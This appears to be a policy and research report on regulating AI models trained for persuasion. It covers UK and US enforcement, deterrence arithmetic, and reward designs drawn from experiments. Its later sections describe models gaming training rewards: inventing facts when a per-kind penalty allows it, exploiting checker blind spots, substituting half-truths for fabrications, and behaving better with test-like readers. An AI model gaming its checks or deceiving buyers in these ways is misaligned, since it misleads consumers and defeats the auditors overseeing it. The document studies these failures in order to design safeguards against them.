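Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine companies without going to court, and it does not need an earlier order or notice either. A company with worldwide turnover of £200 million could face a fine of up to £20 million for a first violation.

The CMA opened its first investigations under these powers in November 2025, into the ticket sites StubHub and viagogo, the AA and BSM driving schools, Gold's Gym, and the retailers Wayfair, Appliances Direct and Marks Electrical. It was examining fees that companies revealed late, sales that may not have ended when the advertised deadline passed, and extras that customers had to opt out of. None of these investigations concerned text written by a model. But rewarding a model for sales can teach it to state false deadlines, and the CMA could fine a company for such a claim whether or not anyone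 there had chosen the words.

### The FTC in late 2026

The FTC's current priorities lie mostly elsewhere. Mufarrige's speech focused on prices, children's privacy and promoting AI innovation. The early October cases in *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm newsletter, included ones against a car dealer and a contact lens retailer accused of advertising prices that left out mandatory fees. In another, a martial arts franchisor and its sales organisation agreed to pay $1.85 million over misleading claims to prospective studio owners. In September the agency settled with two payment processors for $12 million and $4.85 million, according to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)*.

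One priority does overlap with persuasion training. Newsroom America's *FTC Warns 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers and Lead Generators Over Deceptive Advertising* (2026) reports that on 29 October FTC staff were sending warning letters to 25 companies that sell health plans or collect potential customers' details (lead generators). Two lead generators, Assurance IQ and MediaAlpha, had agreed in 2025 to pay a combined $145 million. Lead generators earn money when people click and fill in forms, so they would benefit from a model trained to get clicks. Many of their readers also need insurance urgently and can't easily tell what a plan covers.

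The FTC's capacity is limited. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in 2025 that he planned to reduce the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, and those employees also handle mergers and competition cases. In the 2025 fiscal year the agency received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls alone. It has since become responsible for making platforms remove intimate images published without consent. In September 2026 the House of Representatives advanced a bill that would put the FTC at the centre of a new task force on scams. *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts* (Bracken, 2026) reports that a senior Democrat doubted whether the weakened agency could do the job.

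The FTC has also become less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by former FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Lawyers at Wiley expect enforcement to shift more with changes of administration (*FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, Law360). A company planning several years of persuasion training therefore cannot assume that the present restraint towards AI tools will last. A less sympathetic commission could later review what the company does now.

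### Does enforcement change advertising?

Research on older advertising suggests that enforcement can work, but that much depends on who checks the claims.

False claims can be very profitable. Anita Rao and Emily Wang (2017) studied sales of packaged products whose makers had settled FTC charges over false health claims. After the companies dropped the claims, demand fell by 12 to 67 per cent, depending on the product. Publicity about the cases may account for some of the decline, but the estimates suggest that a company can lose a large share of its sales when it stops making a false claim.

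An FTC complaint can be expensive even without a fine. Sam Peltzman (1981) compared the share prices of companies accused of false advertising with the rest of the stock market around the time of the complaint. The companies lost a few per cent of their market value on average, although they were usually only ordered to stop the advertising. For a company worth $10 billion, a 3 per cent fall is $300 million. The risk of such a loss gives large, well-known companies a strong reason to be careful, but it does not restrain a seller that has no publicly traded shares and can start again under another name.

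Publishers can also stop false ads before anyone sees them. In its 2003 Red Flag initiative, the FTC asked newspapers, magazines and broadcasters to refuse weight-loss ads that made any of seven claims it considered scientifically impossible, such as substantial weight loss without diet or exercise. Rosemary Avery and colleagues (2013) found that these claims became less common after the initiative. In the FTC's surveys, the share of weight-loss ads containing an obviously false claim fell from almost half in 2001 to 15 per cent in 2004. A comparison over time cannot prove that the initiative caused the whole decline, especially as the government banned the popular diet ingredient ephedra in 2004. But the result is encouraging for persuasion training, because a platform could screen machine-written ads for a list of forbidden claims at little cost.

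Customers can check claims themselves when the truth is easy to see. Jonathan Zinman and Eric Zitzewitz (2016) compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with records from government weather stations. The resorts reported substantially more fresh snow at weekends, when more people are free to ski, but the weather stations recorded no such pattern. An early version of the paper put the difference at 23 per cent. Resorts with more to gain exaggerated more. After a phone app began letting skiers post conditions from the slopes, the exaggeration fell sharply, especially at resorts with good phone reception.

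Claims about snowfall are unusually easy to check, since anyone on the mountain can see how much has fallen. Someone who takes a supplement for memory may never know whether it worked. Customers who each receive a different message also can't warn one another as easily as skiers looking at the same slope can.

### The deterrence sum

A company that cares only about money will use a misleading claim if

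G > p × F

where G is the extra profit from the claim, p is the chance of being caught, and F is what the company loses if that happens. F includes refunds, penalties, legal costs and lost business.

Suppose a misleading claim in a national television campaign would earn a company an extra $5 million. Rivals and regulators can all see the campaign, so the company has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, which would cost it $30 million in total. The expected loss is $6 million, more than the gain, so the company does better to tell the truth. If it only had to return the $5 million, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the misleading claim would be more profitable. Refunds alone deter a purely profit-seeking company only if it is certain to be caught.

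Now suppose the company earns the same $5 million from 10,000 misleading variants generated by a model, each of which runs for three days and adds $500. A regulator has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing any given variant. When one is noticed, the company withdraws it and pays $20,000, so its expected loss is $20 per variant, against a gain of $500. Over the whole campaign, it would expect to pay $200,000 and keep $4.8 million.

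The company is nevertheless very likely to be caught at least once. If the chances of detection are independent, the probability that regulators notice none of the variants is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. On average, they would notice ten. If there is a one-in-five chance that they then demand the company's records, find the other variants and impose the full $30 million cost, the expected loss returns to about $6 million. Giving regulators better access to records could therefore deter this company more than a modest increase in the payment for each ad.

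Per-violation penalties would change the calculation further. If the company had already received a relevant penalty notice and a court counted every variant as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum at the 2025 rate would be about $531 million. A court would be unlikely to impose that much for a $5 million gain, but even at a tenth of that amount, the expected penalty would exceed the gain if the chance of being caught were above about 9 per cent.

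These figures matter only if someone at the company does the calculation. A model trained on clicks receives its reward within hours, while a penalty may come years later and appear only in the company's accounts. The threat of a fine can therefore change what the model writes only through the people who design its training.

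## Can the legal standard be written into training?

A company can turn much of deception law into checks on a model's output. The rule on net impression is the hardest to automate because it depends on what readers come to believe. The company also has to decide how a failed check affects the reward. In the most direct published test, penalties removed more than half of the forbidden tactics, but the penalized models gained much less persuasiveness than models trained without penalties.

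### From legal rules to a specification

The table translates the FTC's main rules into a training specification, which sets out what a model may write and how the company will score it.

| Legal rule | Requirement in the specification | What a program can check | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | A file of approved claims, each with its evidence and conditions | Whether a claim has an entry in the file | Whether the evidence is good enough |
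| False claims | No factual statement without support in the file | Prices, numbers and named features, and paraphrases less reliably | Whether a vague phrase states a fact |
| Half-truths | A list of facts that must appear alongside certain claims | Whether the fact is there | Which facts belong on the list, and whether readers will notice them |
| Net impression | A limit on how many readers a text may mislead | Estimates from simulated readers | What real readers believe, and how many misled readers are too many |
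| Targeted audiences | The same limit for each susceptible group | Separate results for each group | Which groups to test |

The file for the fictional Larkfield 200 air purifier would contain the claim that the purifier removed 99 per cent of dust and pollen, and the test conditions. A program can confirm that the entry cites a laboratory report. But the seller has to answer for the judgement of whether experts would accept the report, even if a model helps to read it.

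A rule that requires a pitch to include certain facts must also specify when they are required. For example, the rule could say that any pitch giving both the 99 per cent figure and the noise level at low speed must also give the noise level at top speed. That would stop the pitch that combined 99 per cent with 28 decibels, but only if someone had foreseen the combination.

A belief test can catch combinations that nobody foresaw, provided it asks the right questions. Researchers could ask readers how loud the purifier is while it cleans the room. The requirement would then be

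m(g) − c(g) ≤ t, for every group g

where m(g) is the percentage of group g that holds a false belief after reading the pitch, c(g) is the percentage that holds it after reading a neutral version, and t is the limit. The law supplies no exact value for t. The FTC relied on figures as low as 9 per cent in early cases, so a cautious company would go well below that. In the EU, meeting the limit would not settle the matter, because the average consumer test is not a statistical one.

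A low overall average can hide a group in which many people are misled. Suppose a pitch convinces 40 per cent of readers with asthma, but only 4 per cent of other readers, that the purifier will ease their breathing. If 5 per cent of readers have asthma, the overall figure is 5.8 per cent. The pitch would pass an overall limit of 6 per cent but fail if the company applied that limit to each group.

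### What reduced forbidden tactics

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to make their Old Bailey prosecutors argue more honestly against the sceptical juror. They measured success by counting how many of 11 forbidden tactics appeared in each game.

Describing the allowed and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the forbidden ones by 6.2 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers then trained the models to imitate 614 arguments in which an automated auditor had found no forbidden tactics. When the arguments came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the reductions were 45.1 per cent for the smaller model and 16.4 per cent for the larger one. But the forbidden tactics quickly returned once the models were trained on belief change alone. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer of them than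 the original models did after the same amount of this training.

Other experiments also suggest that instructions are a weak safeguard. When Abdulhai and colleagues told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be truthful while selling a house, it scored 0.75 for belief misalignment, no better than its 0.67 without the instruction. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings, and tried six versions of an honesty instruction on four models. Under pressure to win sales, between 43 and 93 per cent of the product features that the models added were false. The most effective version warned that lying would damage the seller's reputation, but it worked only on the two closed commercial models.

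Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic that the auditor found in a game:

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · k

Here k is the number of kinds found, and the other terms are the original reward for changing the juror's belief. After 200 training steps, with the instructions still in the prompt, the results were as follows.

| Model and preparation | Forbidden tactics per game | Increase in the juror's belief |
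|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, instructions only | 56.7% fewer | 27.3% larger |
| 8 billion parameters, instructions only | 55.3% fewer | 26.0% larger |
| 4 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% fewer | 31.0% larger |
| 8 billion parameters, GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% fewer | 48.5% larger |

The models still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty. After training on belief change alone, the smaller model raised the juror's belief by about 76 per cent more than it had before training, and the bigger model by about 132 per cent more. The penalised models achieved roughly a fifth to two-fifths of that improvement. The comparison is approximate, because the prompts and the length of training differed.

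Most of the reduction came from fewer coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to conclude. Distortion, which includes false information and misrepresentation, was harder to remove. Advertising law forbids distortion but usually allows a salesperson to tell customers what to think, so the 55 to 72 per cent reductions overstate how much closer the models came to meeting the legal standard.

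The models that learned to spot fabrications almost perfectly still used about as many forbidden tactics. Their training examples included real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence reworded, so the models could not rely on length or style. Being able to recognise a false claim seems to help little unless the reward depends on the claim being true.

The overall pattern held with a 14-billion-parameter model, with a different model as juror, and in house sales and nutrition advice. But the same Qwen model played the juror, audited the transcripts, and imposed the penalties, so some of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning what it fails to detect.

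### When a false claim still pays

With a penalty of 0.3, a forbidden tactic still increases the prosecutor's reward if it raises the juror's belief, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 30 percentage points. The auditor records only whether each kind of tactic appears in a game, so a prosecutor who has invented one fact can invent five more (the numbers are made up for illustration) without further penalty.

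| Argument | Increase in belief | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forbidden tactics | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| One invented witness | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Six invented facts | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Six invented facts, and telling the juror what to conclude | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The penalty for one invention is larger than its gain, but six together score higher than the honest argument. Telling the juror what to conclude adds only 0.05 and brings another penalty of 0.30, so training would discourage it. This difference may help explain why distortion was harder to remove than coercion, although Wei and colleagues did not test that explanation.

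The company could deduct 0.3 for every false claim, which would reduce the reward for a text with six invented claims to −1.00. Among honest texts, those with many facts would then lose the most reward to the auditor's mistakes. As with fines, the chance of detection also matters. If the auditor misses one invented claim in three, the expected penalty for each falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

The training method, GRPO, can weaken the penalty further because it compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. If every attempt contains an invented fact, every attempt loses 0.3, and the most persuasive one still scores highest. Good examples before training may help partly because they lead the model to produce some honest attempts to compare with the others.

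Under a legal prohibition, a seller can't excuse a false claim by showing that it was unusually effective. High sales strengthen the case against the claim because they are evidence that it was material. A soft penalty instead lets sales offset falsity, so the most effective false claims still earn a positive total reward. The risk-control reward in Baidu's RELATE could have the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues combine it with predicted sales in a single reward.

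### Rejecting false text outright

A company can come closer to a prohibition by giving no reward to any text that fails a check:

r = s(y) if y passes every check, and 0 otherwise

where s(y) is the sales score for text y. Suppose an honest Larkfield pitch sells to 5 per cent of readers and a pitch that falsely promises to remove cooking smells sells to 8 per cent. If the checker catches 90 per cent of the false pitches, their average score is 0.8, far below the honest pitch's 5. The false claim would pay only if the checker missed more than 62.5 per cent of them.

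A strict checker that rejects text outright may also reject honest text, and if it rejects nearly everything early in training, the model has little to learn from. This is another reason to begin with good examples. The company can also run the same checks after training and replace any rejected text with text that a person has approved.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) offers a more detailed design. It uses fixed programs to check whatever they can verify and a language model to check the rest, giving the model only the context it needs for each check. It handles critical violations separately from ordinary quality scores. Its examples are repetitive text and answers in the wrong language, but a company could treat false claims the same way.

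### Learning to satisfy the checker

The 90 per cent detection rate in the Larkfield example is an average. If the checker always misses "leaves your kitchen fresh after frying", that sentence gets the full 8. During training, the model tries many phrasings and the successful ones become more common, so it can end up exploiting such gaps without anyone looking for them.

Even a perfect checker would miss problems that its list of requirements didn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to satisfy the listed criteria while getting worse at things the list left out, such as factual precision and relevance. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the list, but preferred the original model when they judged without it.

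Omissions were a gap of this kind in the Old Bailey experiment. Wei and colleagues' list of forbidden tactics does not include leaving out inconvenient facts, and they told the auditor not to count unjustified inferences from real evidence as false information. In the theft case where a prosecutor had invented a handwritten note and surveillance video, a penalised model argued from real evidence. A constable had found the victim's clothes under a bed in a back room, and one defendant had unlocked the door. Over two rounds, the juror's probability of guilt rose from 10 to 82 per cent.

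In those two rounds, the prosecutor did not mention that the other defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. She said she did not know how it had got into the back room. Her testimony complicates the story without clearing anyone. In a real trial the defence could raise it, but an advertisement has no opposing lawyer to point out what it omits. A seller that relied on this kind of penalty could replace invented facts with half-truths, and the company's measurements would show the drop in invented facts but not the half-truths.

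*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) rates a seller's honesty about its lowest acceptable price on a scale from 0 to 4. A seller scores 0 for lying, 1 for misleading without technically lying, 2 for staying silent about information that would hurt its position, and higher for greater openness. Advertising law would normally prohibit the conduct scored 0 or 1, but it does not require a seller to reveal its lowest price. Silence about a $45 replacement filter, however, can be deceptive if the ad has led buyers to expect no further costs. A single honesty score can't distinguish these two kinds of silence, so a checker's list of required facts has to depend on the product and on what else the ad claims.

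Varying the checks makes them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria from the scoring list at each training step, so a model gains less from any one formula. A company should not do this with the ban on false claims, because the model would earn rewards for lying whenever the ban was missing. It could instead keep the ban in place and vary the questions that simulated readers answer about each text.

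### Rewarding accurate beliefs

A company can reward the model for leaving readers with accurate beliefs instead of penalising particular tactics. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model playing a house seller this way, and it misled buyers much less but did worse at the sales task. A milder method, training the model to imitate a filtered set of conversations, reduced the score for misleading the buyer from 0.42 to 0.25 and left the task score at 0.52. The results varied widely between conversations, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

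This reward can still be incomplete. The house seller's score covered five features: size, noise, garage, basement and backyard. Hiding a damp problem would not lower that score. For an advertisement, the company would need to write questions about every fact that matters to buyers, and add more when complaints revealed a misunderstanding it had not expected.

### Asking buyers later

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding a shopping assistant for how satisfied customers are after they learn what they bought. Waiting for real customers would be slow, so during training a language model simulated the purchase and its outcome before rating the conversation. The assistant cannot improve its rating by raising false hopes, because its words do not affect whether the product has the promised feature.

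In a test of the method, 200 people questioned an assistant to find products with certain features. One assistant was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the simulated outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met the requirement | 2.65 | 3.71 |
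| Regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the assistants. The method suits products whose faults become obvious, such as a television with the wrong resolution. It works less well for a supplement that does nothing, because buyers may never find out and may stay satisfied. A high rating also does not make an unsupported claim lawful.

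Complaints could provide a signal without requiring anyone to know the truth about each product. Yang and colleagues designed a reputation penalty for their simulated marketplace:

P = c · (1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ)

D is the seller's complaint rate, r is its reputation from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold that allows for mistaken complaints, and c sets the overall severity. A flat penalty cost honest sellers 9 per cent of their sales, because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. It was also too lenient on trusted sellers, whose claims buyers scrutinise less. The threshold removed the loss for honest sellers. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for complaints above the threshold was 4.6 times as large for the most trusted seller as for a seller with no reputation.

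The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They fabricated much less when the system also prompted them to reconsider what might have caused a fall in their score. These models were not learning from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty would do in training. The penalty would also fail if misled buyers were hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, as might be true of the supplement's buyers.

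### A duty to design for fairness

Willis proposes presuming that a business caused its customers' false beliefs, which would give companies a reason to build such safeguards. She argues that they would then design their systems to produce accurate beliefs and pursue profit only within that limit, an approach she calls "fair marketing by design". This resembles rejecting deceptive output outright more than applying a soft penalty to it, because extra profit can't compensate for confusion.

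In an earlier article, *Performance-Based Consumer Law*, Willis compares this approach to emissions standards. A regulator would set a standard for how well customers must understand a product, each company would work out how to meet it, and the regulator would monitor the results. Jotwell, a website where law professors review scholarship, describes possible consequences for companies whose customers misunderstand important terms. Regulators could use survey results to decide whom to investigate, courts could refuse to enforce the misunderstood terms, or the law could treat missing the standard as illegal in itself.

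Willis also objects to court orders and settlements that dictate a company's wording in detail. In her abstract, which a law professor's blog reprinted in *reading list* (2017), she argues that companies can follow such orders precisely and still deceive. Persuasion training makes this more likely, since a model can learn to mislead customers while including the required wording. An order that limited how many customers the company misled would be harder to evade.

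A performance standard can still lead to cheating. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A sales model might similarly behave better with readers who resemble test participants, even if nobody designed it to. Regulators would therefore need to survey actual customers as well as volunteers.

### Tests, records and audits

Plaintiffs and regulators use copy tests as evidence after an ad has run, but passing one could also be a condition of releasing a model. A company could test a random sample of 500 pitches rather than every sentence, showing each pitch to four people and a neutral version to 2,000 others. If about 10 per cent of each group held the false belief, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be roughly 2 percentage points. At $2 a person, the test would cost $8,000, which a large seller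 could afford but many small shops could not. The developer or platform could run it once for all the shops that use the same model, though each shop's products would still need their own checks.

Such a test measures the model's average behaviour and could miss a rare but serious claim. It would also go out of date when the company retrained the model, but repeating the full copy test after every update would be impractical. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic checks on every version and repeat the human test after any substantial change to the reward, the products or the audience.

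Records would help outsiders judge whether these safeguards were adequate. In its advice on the FTC's 2026 proposal, the law firm Steptoe tells companies to consider whether they properly document competing objectives and their decisions about steering models. For persuasion training, the useful records would include the reward formula and its weights, the model versions, the texts that failed checks, and a random sample of those that passed. Anyone who saw the penalty of 0.3 in the Old Bailey experiment, for example, could work out from the formula alone which false claims would still increase the reward.

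Law professor Oren Bar-Gill would ideally have companies show regulators the components of their algorithms. But he says in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) that some companies use systems their own programmers do not fully understand. This is less of an obstacle to auditing persuasion training, because people can read the reward formula even if they can't explain the model's internal calculations.

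An auditor should test the model on new products and questions, using a different checker from the one in training. Otherwise the audit could repeat the company's mistakes. In the Old Bailey study, human reviewers checked transcripts from before training and from step 100 of penalised training, but the main results come from step 200, after the models had twice as long to learn what the study's auditor missed.
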